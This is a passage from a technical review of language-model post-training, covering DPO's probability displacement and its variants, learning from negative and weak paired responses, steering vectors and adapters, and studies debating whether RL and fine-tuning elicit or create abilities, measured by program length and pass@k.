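Displacement is harmless if the probability goes to an equally good response, such as "yes" in place of "Yes", but it can also undo the training. When Razin and colleagues used DPO to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Displacement is also risky in mathematics because only a few responses to a problem are correct. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO lowered scores on mathematics and reasoning.

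*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) proves that the DPO loss can also be derived from a problem that penalises moving away from the original model only on responses in the dataset. If some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as those in it, every optimal solution cuts the responses in the dataset to at most 37% of their original probability. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that DPO has no preference signal for a response that never appears in a pair. Probability taken from the responses in a pair can therefore move to responses that nobody has compared with any other.

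### What the variants change

The simplest repair adds the SFT loss on the chosen response:

loss = DPO loss − λ log π(y_w|x)

With λ above zero, lowering the chosen response's probability directly increases the loss. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, tested this combination on Qwen3.5-4B, averaging log-probabilities over each response's tokens and setting λ to 0.5. The chosen responses stayed about as likely as before, and more than 96% of the margin came from making the rejected responses less likely.

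Keeping the chosen responses likely did not protect the model's other abilities equally. On Yuan's three tasks based on company filings, accuracy fell by 0.55 points at extracting details from a passage, 3.5 points at writing a call to a software tool, and 30 points at sorting queries into five categories. The sorting task requires only a label, but most of the training pairs favoured answers of about 200 words, which may explain why accuracy fell most there. Yuan did not run the same training without the likelihood term, so the experiment can't show how much harm the term prevented.

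Partway through training, accuracy on the extraction task was 61.6% under strict matching, because the model had mostly begun writing "1" where the answer key had "Item 1". Accuracy was 98.8% when the scoring accepted both forms, so the model could still find the answer.

SimPO removes the reference model. Its loss, as *RainbowPO* (2024) sets it out, is

−log σ((β/|y_w|) log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l|x) − γ)

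where |y| is the number of tokens in a response and γ is a lead that the chosen response should have. One motive is that DPO rewards changes in probability, while a model generates text according to the probabilities themselves. If a chosen response goes from one in a million to one in ten thousand while the rejected one falls from 10% to 5%, DPO's margin is large and positive, but the model still strongly favours the rejected response. SimPO compares the current probabilities directly. Dividing by length matters too, since *SimPO* (2024) found that without it, reward became strongly correlated with length. The price of dropping the reference model is that nothing in the loss measures how far the model has moved from its starting point.

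Pipano and colleagues kept the reference model and let β vary. In their variant, SquaredPO, if a response's probability halves, its effective β doubles, which should counteract further falls. Razin and colleagues changed the data instead, discarding the pairs whose responses the model represented most similarly. In their refusal experiments, this worked better than adding a likelihood term. Changing the loss may matter less than one would expect from the number of variants. Yuan cites a 2026 comparison by Li in which none of 20 variants beat plain DPO after correction for multiple comparisons.

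### What the rejected half of a pair does

Training against unwanted text is older than preference tuning of chatbots. In 2019, Sean Welleck and colleagues introduced unlikelihood training, partly to stop models repeating themselves. For an unwanted token with probability p, the penalty is −log(1 − p). It is 0.69 when p is 50% and 0.01 when p is 1%, so it has little effect once the token is rare. Minimising log p instead has no lower limit, because going from 1% to 0.01% lowers that loss by as much as going from 100% to 1%. Training can therefore keep lowering the loss indefinitely without improving the output.

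A negative example also doesn't specify what the model should produce instead, so the new answer depends largely on the model's existing probabilities. Suppose a model answers the Burkina Faso question with Bobo-Dioulasso 60% of the time, Ouagadougou 30% and "I don't know" 10%. If we treat each answer as a single token and apply one large update against Bobo-Dioulasso, each alternative's score rises in proportion to its current probability, so Ouagadougou's rises most. With a step size of 5, the probabilities become about 5%, 85% and 10%. The model now usually gives the right answer, even though the training example contained only a wrong one, because it already had the fact. If its second choice had been another wrong city, the same update would have produced a different error.

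That calculation covers one update with nothing else in the loss. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) studied a whole training run. They collected the final model's answers to held-out prompts, then calculated at saved checkpoints whether each half of the loss was moving the model towards or away from those answers.

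Training only on unwanted responses moved the model steadily towards its final answers, in line with the single-step account. With DPO, the pattern depended on the prompts. On prompts like those in the training data, the chosen responses accounted for most of the movement towards the final answers. On prompts from a different dataset, the chosen responses at first moved the model towards its final answers while the rejected responses moved it away, and later in training the two swapped roles. Removing either set of responses while it was moving the model away lowered the model's win rate, so the opposing updates were useful.

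In PPO and GRPO, the negative half pushed the model away from its final answers throughout training. The study's interpretation is that penalising poor samples keeps the model exploring alternatives. These measurements show the direction of an update but not whether it improves the model, because the final answers may not be good.

### Learning from two weak responses

If a model learned from the content of the chosen response, training it on responses worse than its own should make it worse. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested whether the difference between two weak responses is enough to improve a stronger model.

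Their clearest experiment concerned a trivial behaviour, the number of bold section headings in a response. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 on average before training.

| Training | Headings afterwards |
|---|---|
| SFT on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

SFT moved the model towards the number of headings in its examples. DPO's pairs showed which way to change but not where to stop, so the model went far beyond anything in the data, until it was turning nearly every word into a heading.

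A second experiment targeted general quality. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered the same 50,000 prompts, and DPO trained the larger model to prefer its own answers to the smaller model's. Every chosen answer was therefore one it could already write. Its average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3, while SFT on the same chosen answers lowered it to 62.7 and reversing the preferences lowered it to 63.2. The gain is small, but the reversed pairs contained the same text, so the text alone cannot account for it.

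Geng and colleagues then applied the idea at full scale to Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the version of Tülu 3 before preference tuning. In the original recipe, the responses came from models of up to 72 billion parameters, and GPT-4o judged them. Geng and colleagues instead paired responses from two small models to the same roughly 271,000 prompts and always marked the response from the larger of the two as preferred.

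| Preference data | Chosen model's own average | Average after DPO | GSM8K (arithmetic) | PopQA (factual recall) | AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 57.2 | 76.0 | 29.6 | 12.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 | 79.8 | 29.9 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 | 81.5 | 30.3 | 24.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 | 83.4 | 31.7 | 36.1 |
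| Original Tülu 3 pairs | – | 63.0 | 84.2 | 30.3 | 32.8 |

The best weak pairs worked as well as the original data. Factual recall changed much less than conversation. On another model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, the PopQA score stayed at 23.6 while the overall average rose from 50.0 to 55.0. The Qwen 3B model scores only 15.7 on PopQA, so it had few such facts to pass on. These results are consistent with the training having changed behaviour more than factual knowledge.

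"Weak" is a loose description of Qwen 2.5 3B, which is about as good as the starting model on average and twice as good on the MATH benchmark, at 63.1 against 31.2. The student's rise to 42.6 on that benchmark could therefore come partly from the content of the chosen responses. The result with the 1.5-billion-parameter model is cleaner evidence on arithmetic. That model scores 66.2 on GSM8K, well below the student's initial 76.0, and the student still improved to 79.8.

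A bigger quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses usually helped, but the gains levelled off beyond about 0.55 points on a five-point scale. Training on two of the datasets made the student worse. In both, the chosen responses came from a 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from a 14- or 32-billion-parameter model. The likelihoods of both the chosen and the rejected responses fell during that training. Geng and colleagues suspect that the student was learning to avoid responses better than its own.

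They also prove a simplified version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, where each model is a direction and is more accurate the closer it lies to the true direction. Suppose the better teacher has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the true direction and the worse one 0.1. Subtracting the worse teacher from the better one leaves a component of 0.2 along the true direction, which can improve even a student whose similarity is already 0.8. The rest of the difference is error, but in a space with many dimensions it is usually almost perpendicular to the student's own errors, so it does little damage if training stops in time.

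Training on the contrast between two responses avoids teaching facts only when the responses agree on those facts. If the chosen response names Ouagadougou and the rejected one names Bobo-Dioulasso, the model learns to name Ouagadougou. Yuan's pairs had a milder version of this problem, because GPT-4o-mini removed numbers and dates from the rejected responses to make their style worse. The pairs therefore differed in factual detail as well as style.

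### Fine-tuning on opposite preferences

Pairs can also teach a model to switch between two behaviours on request. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences*, labelled the same scenario under two opposed preferences, such as taking risks and avoiding them. The prompt states the preference, and the loss adds two ordinary SFT losses:

loss = −λ₊ log π(y₊|x, p₊) − λ₋ log π(y₋|x, p₋)

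There is no rejected response. Each answer is right under one preference and wrong under the other, and each update includes both. The group trained three models of three to eight billion parameters on 1,000 examples. On a new set of multiple-choice dilemmas, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored as follows:

| Training | Accuracy, one preference | Accuracy, its opposite |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 63.5% |
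| SFT on one preference | 85.3% | 35.3% |
| SFT on both | 85.1% | 74.2% |
| Paired fine-tuning | 88.3% | 81.8% |

Training on one preference taught the model to favour that kind of answer even when the prompt asked for the opposite. When the data includes both preferences, the scenario no longer predicts the answer, so the model has to use the stated preference. Much of the benefit comes from the data rather than paired fine-tuning's special loss. On a second dataset, plain SFT on both preferences gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the same 96.67% accuracy as paired fine-tuning.

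Scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, changed by no more than 1.3 points. This is reasonable evidence against broad damage, but an average over multiple-choice questions would not reveal a few facts gained or lost.

### Steering directions

Steering leaves the weights alone and changes the model's activations while it runs. In contrastive activation addition, a developer runs the model on matched examples that differ in one behaviour, such as the same question followed by a cautious answer and by a reckless one. The developer averages the activations at a chosen layer for each set and subtracts one average from the other:

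v = average(h | cautious) − average(h | reckless)

Adding a multiple of v at that layer should make later answers more cautious, and subtracting it should make them more reckless. For an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, v has 4,096 numbers. These come from the model's own activations, so the method can add very little new factual information. Removing the vector restores the original model exactly, but a developer can make the change last by training the model to imitate its steered outputs.

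The vector v captures every systematic difference between the two sets of examples. If the cautious answers are also longer, v will partly encode length. Adding v also shifts the activations in the same way on every prompt, including those where caution is irrelevant. A large enough shift takes the activations outside the range that later layers normally handle, which degrades the text.

The paired fine-tuning experiments included this kind of steering as a baseline. Steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards one preference raised its average accuracy from 51.9% to 76.4% on the new dilemmas, but lowered it from 71.3% to 49.0% on the second dataset. Both sides' scores fell there, whereas a simple shift towards one preference should have raised one at the expense of the other. This suggests that the vector interfered with the model's ability to answer the questions.

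### How steering differs from changing weights

*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows when changing a model's activations can replace changing its weights. If a weight matrix W acts on an activation h, changing the weights adds ΔW·h to the output, while changing the activation adds W·Δh. The two can match for small changes, but only if Δh varies with h. A fixed steering vector is the same for every input, so it can't reproduce a weight update whose effect depends on the input.

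They therefore trained small adapters that use the current activation to calculate a shift. They placed each adapter at the end of a layer block, after the skip connection adds the block's input x to the block's own computation F(x). The adapters had at most 0.04% as many trainable parameters as the full model, but came within 0.2 to 0.9 points of full fine-tuning, averaged over six reasoning tasks. A single learned vector per layer fell short of full fine-tuning by 1.7 points on Llama-3.1-8B and 3.4 on Qwen 3 4B.

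The two approaches still differ in the changes they can make. Fine-tuning a block's weights can alter F(x) but leaves x as it was, whereas a linear adapter after the block acts on the sum x + F(x). Suppose fine-tuning doubles F(x). When x is 3 and F(x) is 1, the output goes from 4 to 5, and an adapter that multiplies the sum by 1.25 gives the same result. When x is 1 and F(x) is 3, the sum is again 4, so the adapter again gives 5, but fine-tuning gives 7. Training both together, with a constraint that kept them from learning the same change, sometimes worked better than either alone.

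These adapters learn from the same examples and the same loss as SFT, so changing activations does not in itself stop the model from learning the examples' content. The evaluation measured task accuracy but not side effects. With RL, adapters amounting to 0.04% of the parameters raised a small reasoning model's GSM8K accuracy from 10.2% to 84.7%. This hints at elicitation, because the model probably had most of the necessary arithmetic already.

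### Subtracting the weights of two tuned models

A contrast can also be taken between whole models. The developer fine-tunes two copies of a model on the same prompts, one with responses that show the wanted behaviour and one with responses that show its opposite. The edited model is then

θ_new = θ₀ + α(θ₊ − θ₋)

where θ₀ is the original set of weights, θ₊ and θ₋ are the two tuned sets, and α sets the strength. If the copies moved by c + b and c − b, where c is whatever both datasets taught and b is the behaviour, the subtraction leaves 2b. A shared response format should drop out, and so should facts that appear in both datasets. Real networks are not linear, so the cancellation is only approximate.

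The edit changes every weight that either training run changed. If both runs used rank-8 LoRA, the difference between them has rank at most 16 in each weight matrix. Like steering, the edit keeps the effects of any unintended differences between the two datasets, and it applies to every prompt. Unlike in ordinary fine-tuning, no training loss evaluates the combined weights, so too large a value of α can damage the model without anyone noticing until it is tested.

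### Tuning selected layers

Another way to limit a change is to train only some of a model's layers. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared base and fine-tuned versions of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and found that the two versions' internal representations differed most in the final layers. The researchers then divided each model's layers into five blocks and applied LoRA to only some of the blocks, keeping the number of trained parameters nearly constant.

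Training the middle layers worked best. On GSM8K, training only the second of the five blocks of layers brought OLMo2-7B to 37.5%, compared with 28% from training every layer. Training only the last block brought OLMo2-1B to 13.5%, below the 19% from training every layer. The best block to train differed between model sizes, so a developer would need to search for it.

The evidence that this approach protects knowledge is weak. Zhao and colleagues measured perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, on two sets of instruction-following prompts. Perplexity was 14.54 and 13.60 after training only the middle layers, and 14.70 and 13.76 after training all layers, a difference of about 1%. Neither set tests whether the model can still recall particular facts.

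Training only a few parameters also doesn't guarantee small side effects. Yuan's training changed only 0.034% of Qwen3.5-4B's parameters, all in eight of its 32 layers, but the model still lost 30 points on the sorting task.

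## How much post-training adds: theory and repeated sampling

Training a tiny fraction of a model's parameters can change its behaviour a great deal, so the size of an update is a poor guide to how much the model has learned. To test the claim that post-training adds nothing new, researchers must first define "new". Two papers from 2026 propose definitions, one based on what a model could already produce within a realistic number of attempts and the other on how much information it takes to bring a model up to a given score.

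### Accessible support

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, define a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it can practically produce within a finite budget for sampling, search and training. They call post-training elicitation when it makes behaviours in this set more likely, and creation when it enlarges the set. They limit the set to what is practical because a base model gives every string of tokens a nonzero probability, so in a strict sense it can already write any proof or program.

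Their argument starts from the formula for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, in which training multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r/β). For two responses a and b, this gives

log [π*(a) / π*(b)] = log [π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)] + (r(a) − r(b)) / β

A rare good response becomes more likely than a common bad one once its advantage in reward, divided by β, exceeds the log of the ratio of their starting probabilities. Suppose a model gives the right answer 0.1% of the time, and the reward is 1 for the right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The optimal model is right about 13% of the time when β is 0.2, and about 96% of the time when β is 0.1. Scores can therefore rise sharply even when training has only reweighted answers that the model already gave.

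Li and Liu distinguish four situations, the first two of which are elicitation. In the first, the base model already produces the behaviour regularly, and training makes it more dependable. In the second, the behaviour appears only rarely across many samples, and training makes it common. In the third, success depends on a chain of unlikely intermediate steps, as in a long search with tools. This requires changing how the model generates its attempts, such as by using a search that keeps promising partial solutions or by rewarding useful intermediate steps. In the fourth, the model cannot produce the behaviour without new information or a different learning process.

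On this account, the training method alone doesn't determine whether post-training creates an ability or amplifies an existing one. SFT can create an ability if the demonstrations come from a stronger model, and RL may only amplify what was already there. Li and Liu also object to comparing RL with SFT on ordinary demonstrations, because RL has the advantage of a reward that picks out rare successes. A fairer comparison is with rejection fine-tuning that uses the same reward.

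The boundary between elicitation and creation depends on how many attempts the model is allowed. If a model finds a certain solution once in 10,000 attempts, training that makes the solution routine counts as creation for someone who samples 100 times and as elicitation for someone who samples a million times. Li and Liu acknowledge this problem. They call accessible support a diagnostic concept without a unique estimator, and they want anyone who claims a new capability to specify the mechanism behind the gain.

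### Task complexity

Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure adaptation in bits. A task T consists of a set of inputs, the probability of each input and a rule for scoring answers. A program P receives the model's weights, θ, along with each input. The complexity of reaching a score δ is then the length of the shortest program that reaches it:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : P, given θ, scores at least δ on T }

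Without the weights, the same quantity is C(T_δ), and the difference C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ) is the information the model contains about the task. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that for many useful tasks C(T_δ) is large and C(T_δ | θ) is small. For example, a program that solved school mathematics problems without a model would need some way of reading English, but one that could call a good base model may need little more than a prompt.

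No algorithm can compute the length of the shortest program. Researchers can only find programs that work, and each one gives an upper bound on that length. If a 500-byte program reaches 70%, the complexity at 70% is at most 500 bytes, but a 100-byte program that also reaches 70% may exist. Estimating the complexity without the model is even harder, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues cannot measure the difference between the complexity with the model and without it.

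They wrote their programs in Python and did not count existing software libraries towards program size. Some programs contained a prompt with worked examples, some contained training data and fine-tuned the model before answering, and some contained a trained adapter such as LoRA. The programs used the model itself to compress the text they stored, so a token with probability p takes up about log₂(1/p) bits. If we treat Ouagadougou as one token, storing it takes 5.6 bits with a model that gives it a probability of 2%, and 0.15 bits with a model that gives it 90%. Examples full of familiar facts therefore take up little space compared with examples full of unfamiliar ones.

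Some of the programs were very short. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the three base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) raised the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%, and one of about 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. In translation from English to French, 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B's BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, from 22.6 to 34.4. On the instruction-following test IFEval, every model reached its best score with a program of slightly more than 1.25 megabytes.

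A short program can still contain facts. A plain list of the world's capitals takes about two kilobytes, so 151 kilobytes would hold more than 70 such lists. The 545-byte program is better evidence of elicitation because it has little room for anything the model did not already have.

Base models needed far longer programs to reach the best scores that Vergara-Browne and colleagues could get from them:

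| Base model | Task | Best score | Program length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B | GSM8K | 67.6% | about 0.6 megabytes |
| Olmo3-7B | IFEval | 68.5% | about 3 megabytes |
| SmolLM3-3B | GSM8K | 58.4% | about 6.2 gigabytes |

The last figure is roughly the size of SmolLM3's three billion weights at 16 bits each. A program of that length could contain a second, fully fine-tuned copy of the model, so we learn very little from the bound about how much information the task needs.

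With the developers' own post-trained versions of the same models, making the program longer than about 1.25 kilobytes hardly mattered. Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret this as post-training making pretrained knowledge easier to reach. But if post-training had put new information into the weights, that would also reduce the program length needed, because the program would no longer have to supply that information. They note that both models' post-training included the training data for both tasks. Post-training also raised SmolLM3's best GSM8K score to 82.8%, which none of their programs reached from the base model.

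### Counting trained parameters

The number of parameters that training changes gives another upper bound on how much post-training adds. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the performance gap between a base model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% of the gap takes thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. A logistic curve fits the relationship between the number of parameters trained and the share of the gap recovered across several tasks, model families and model sizes.

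At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold 200 bytes, enough for perhaps 20 place names, while 10,000 hold 20 kilobytes. Recovering the first half of the gap is therefore much stronger evidence of elicitation than recovering the rest. The paper suggests that such curves might eventually help distinguish elicitation from teaching. The natural control is a task that depends on facts the model lacks, where recovery should take many more parameters.

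### Why gains continue with more data

Mohit Raghavendra and colleagues found in 2024 that many tasks needed much more training than the very small amount after which some critics expected performance to level off. *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* (Lambert, Interconnects, 2025) discusses a prominent example, OpenMathInstruct 2, a mathematics dataset on which models kept improving up to 14.3 million examples.

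Lambert still favours elicitation for several reasons. Most of the improvement on that dataset came early in training, and RL on a few thousand problems can improve a model well beyond what training on millions of written solutions achieves. Lambert also considers it safer to assume that a skill appeared in pretraining, because it is hard to show that a skill is entirely new.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply to critics that a higher target score, δ, can require more information, so a small program may produce most of the improvement while further gains need a great deal of data. They also criticise a 2025 experiment in which another group trained only a model's output layer, found that the model did poorly on GSM8K, and concluded that learning to reason is not superficial. Other ways of adapting the model produced shorter and more accurate programs, so the poor result did not show that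 the task needed a lot of new information.

This answer makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because it replaces a claim that could be false with a curve. Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to say how short a program must be, or how high a score, before adaptation counts as superficial. The curve also doesn't show what the extra bits contain, so the model might be learning new methods from the millions of additional mathematics examples or becoming more reliable at old ones.

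### When the base model catches up

Researchers debating whether RL extends a model's reasoning compare models under a budget of attempts rather than bits. The sceptical case rests largely on work by Yang Yue and colleagues (2025). According to Qu's summary in *Primitives and Paths* (2026), they found that RL-trained models did much better than their base models on a single attempt (pass@1), but that the advantage often disappeared when both had many attempts. They interpret this to mean that RL makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already reach.

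Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, reproduced this pattern with Qwen3-4B-Base on 120 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. They also tested a hybrid of the two models, shown in the last row:

| | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@128 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 52.5% | 61.6% |
| After RL | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 57.1% | 61.4% |
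| Hybrid | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 61.0% | 67.5% |

The pass@k curves can cross at a smaller k. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that RL raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%.

At every step, the hybrid compares the two models' most likely next tokens. If they match, it samples from the base model as usual. If they differ, which happens at about 4% of positions, it uses the RL model's most likely token. The hybrid recovered 90.5% of the RL gain at pass@1. At 256 attempts, it solved 6.1 percentage points more problems than the RL model (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 11.0). Its lead over the base model was similar but less certain.

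The hybrid result complicates the sceptical interpretation. In sets of sixteen responses, the RL model averaged 3.2 different openings, compared with 15.6 for the base model and 9.7 for the hybrid. Equal scores at pass@256 could therefore result from two opposite effects, with RL improving some decisions but making the model's attempts less varied. Zhang and colleagues caution that they have not shown the loss of variety caused the difference.

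They also tested whether RL merely makes the base model's likely responses even more likely. They sampled whole responses from the base model with probability proportional to the fourth power of their original probability. On MATH-500, an easier benchmark, this recovered 18% to 27% of the RL gain across three models. On the AIME it brought no consistent improvement, although it also left more responses without a final answer. Rewarding correct answers therefore appears to do more than favour responses that were already likely.

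Making the base model begin with "Alright", the RL model's usual first word, nonetheless recovered 35% of the gain. Inserting "Wait" at fixed points, to imitate how the RL model checks its work, cut accuracy from 10.0% to 4.5%. The RL model often uses "Wait", but the word's benefit seems to depend on where it appears.

Some early gains from RL come from formatting answers correctly. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, gave a small Qwen model a short course of RL on mathematics. Its accuracy rose from 5.0% to 17.5% when answers had to be in the required format, but changed much less when the grader ignored format. The researchers then steered the original model towards the internal features that RL had strengthened, most of them related to formatting, and it scored 19.2%. With 2,000 further steps of RL, accuracy without regard to format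 rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer training improved the model's reasoning somewhat.

Du and colleagues also examined 29 problems that another Qwen model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. This is weak evidence about the limits of RL, because the base model solved them 23.5% of the time on a single attempt.

### Why some gaps do not close

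Several studies found that the RL model's advantage persists or grows with more attempts, possibly because they tested too few attempts to see it disappear. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the RL model was still 8.6 points ahead at 64 attempts and lost its lead only at 256. Databricks' *KARL* (2026), which trained an agent to search collections of documents using three rounds of RL, stops at 16. On a test that required reports on biomedical questions, the best of two attempts by the trained agent scored higher than the best of 16 by the original model. That is a large improvement, but it does not establish which model would lead with more attempts.

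The Databricks team also looked at training questions that the original model had failed in all 16 attempts. The team left these questions out of training, but after RL the agent solved 37.2% of them at least once but not every time. Some of this could be chance. A model with a 5% chance of solving a question on each attempt will often fail 16 times in a row, and without further training it would still have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 new attempts.

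The starting point for RL may matter too. Bansal and colleagues applied RL directly to pretraining checkpoints of their one-billion-parameter model, and both pass@1 and pass@32 rose on GSM8K. For a checkpoint that had seen only four billion tokens, pass@1 rose from about 2% to about 18%. When they ran SFT first, RL still raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. They attribute this to SFT having already trained the model on solutions to the same questions, which left RL to refine them. SFT on about 23 different solutions per question scored higher than RL on pass@8 and pass@32, so the variety of the examples also matters.

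Skipping SFT can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang and colleagues also skipped it and their curves still met at 256 attempts. The results are compatible if the benefit Bansal and colleagues measured at 32 attempts would also have faded with more attempts. The gain from RL also depended on pretraining. On harder problems, adding ten billion math-heavy tokens to pretraining increased the gain much more than quadrupling the model's size did.

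When a task has many steps, modest improvements in each step can greatly raise pass@k, even at high k. If a task takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it completes the task about once in 1,000 attempts, and its pass@64 is about 6%. Raising the success rate per step to 80% brings pass@64 to 99.9%. The model would seem to have gained a new ability, even though it could already do every step.

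This may be why tool-using agents appear in the optimistic studies. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions that required two searches, with the second depending on the result of the first. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, the agent must first find the director's name. On a single attempt, the original model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scored 36.3% and the RL model scored 33.5%. But with 64 attempts, the RL model solved 81 of 100 questions, compared with 77 for the original.

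Zhai and colleagues call this a genuine expansion of the agent's abilities, but the evidence is weak. After RL, the model solved five questions it had not solved before and failed one it had. If each of those six changes had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur 22% of the time. On 100 mathematics problems with no search tool, which the training did not cover, the models before and after RL also differed on six problems, each solving three that the other did not. The comparison with SFT is more convincing. The RL model solved nine search questions that a model fine-tuned on expert searches for the same training problems did not, and failed only one that the SFT model solved. SFT also reduced the average number of different search sequences per question from 40 to 15, while RL slightly increased it.

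They conclude that RL made the model favour strategies it already had, and that much of the improvement came from how it used the documents it found. This is closer to elicitation than the word "expansion" suggests.

Outside information can also move the limit. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) looked for problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts. In each of three rounds, they fine-tuned the model on 20 solutions that a teacher model had written for such problems, then ran RL on problems of suitable difficulty. Averaged over five models and three benchmarks, this raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 cases in which an original model had failed all 256 attempts, but they failed in 38 cases that the original models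 had solved.

The teacher's solutions may have introduced methods that the models lacked, so the gain can't be attributed to RL alone. One of the starting scores also looks too low. Cai and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B solved 20.3% of MATH500 problems on one attempt before training, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured 76.0% for the base version of that model. A difference that large suggests that something about the test, perhaps the prompt or the limit on response length, kept the model from solving problems it was capable of solving. Training that fixed such a problem would raise pass@256 without teaching the model any new mathematics.

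Finally, Qu tested how much RL depends on finding an occasional success, using two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, so 48213 becomes 82134. The other adds three to the first digit and drops any carry, so 82134 becomes 12134. Qu trained three small models on each operation separately until they performed both almost perfectly, then tested them on problems that combined two to four operations. None of the models solved any test problem in 64 attempts.

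RL on combined problems left two of the models at zero. The third, Google's Gemma-3-1B, reached an average of 47.6% at pass@1, likely because, as Qu found, it had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before RL began. After 300 worked examples of combined operations, all three models could solve some problems, and RL then improved each of them.

Qu uses these results to reconcile the two sides. When a model already produces complete solutions, RL mostly makes them more frequent, and the base model can catch up with enough attempts. When a model has the separate skills but rarely combines them, RL can raise pass@k even at large k, as long as some attempts succeed during training. When a skill is missing, RL alone is unlikely to help. This account fits the studies above, but Qu acknowledges that the experiments do not yet show that measuring separate skills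 predicts the effect of RL better than measuring complete solutions. Some models also used the second operation correctly inside longer solutions while failing almost every direct test of it, which counts against measuring skills separately.

Gemma's improvement also shows why "elicitation" and "creation" are hard to apply. RL counts as creating an ability when judged by 64 attempts at each test problem, but as amplifying an existing one when judged by the 128,000 attempts at the training problems.

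### What pass@k cannot show

Repeated failures only put an upper limit on a model's success rate. At 95% confidence, the rate could still be as high as 4.6% after 64 failures in a row, and as high as 1.2% after 256. Zhai and colleagues define an expanded ability as solving a problem that the original model could not solve in any number of attempts. No experiment can establish that the original model would never succeed, and since a language model gives every string some probability, there may be no problems that meet the definition.

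The result also depends on how researchers sample. Zhang and colleagues, like many others, sampled each token only from the most likely tokens that together held 95% of the probability. This reduces errors in long responses, but it gives some unusual continuations zero probability, so a solution that needs one of them will never appear, however large k is.

Lucky guesses cause the opposite error, as they do with capital cities. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. A model that gives more varied answers has more chances to guess correctly. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the base model gave an average of 9.4 different final answers in 16 responses, and the RL model gave 8.0, so luck probably helped the base model more as k grew. Checking the reasoning behind a sample of correct answers, as Yue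 and colleagues did, reduces this problem.

Even when pass@k really increases, the cause is unclear. The model may have learned a theorem it did not know, become better at choosing among methods it already had, or stopped reaching the output length limit before giving its answer. Most of these experiments also used models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and fairly short training runs on mathematics, so they tell us little about leading developers' models, which now go through far more RL.

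## Experiments that track individual facts through fine-tuning

Following individual facts through training helps researchers distinguish new learning from better use of what a model already knew. They test which facts the model can recall, choose some for the fine-tuning data, and hold out others for a final test.

The design relies on most facts being independent. A model can't infer the capital of Mongolia from learning that Ouagadougou is the capital of Burkina Faso. If the training data never mentions Mongolia but the model's answer about that country's capital changes, training has affected either its recall of something it learned earlier or the way it guesses.

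### Sorting facts by how well a model knows them

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, introduced the version of this design that several later studies adopted. They asked PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, questions built from the Wikidata database. They asked each question using ten prompts with different worked examples. For each prompt, the model gave one greedy answer, built from the most likely token at every step, and 16 randomly sampled ones.

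| Category | Rule | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Every greedy answer is right | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Some greedy answers are right | 23% |
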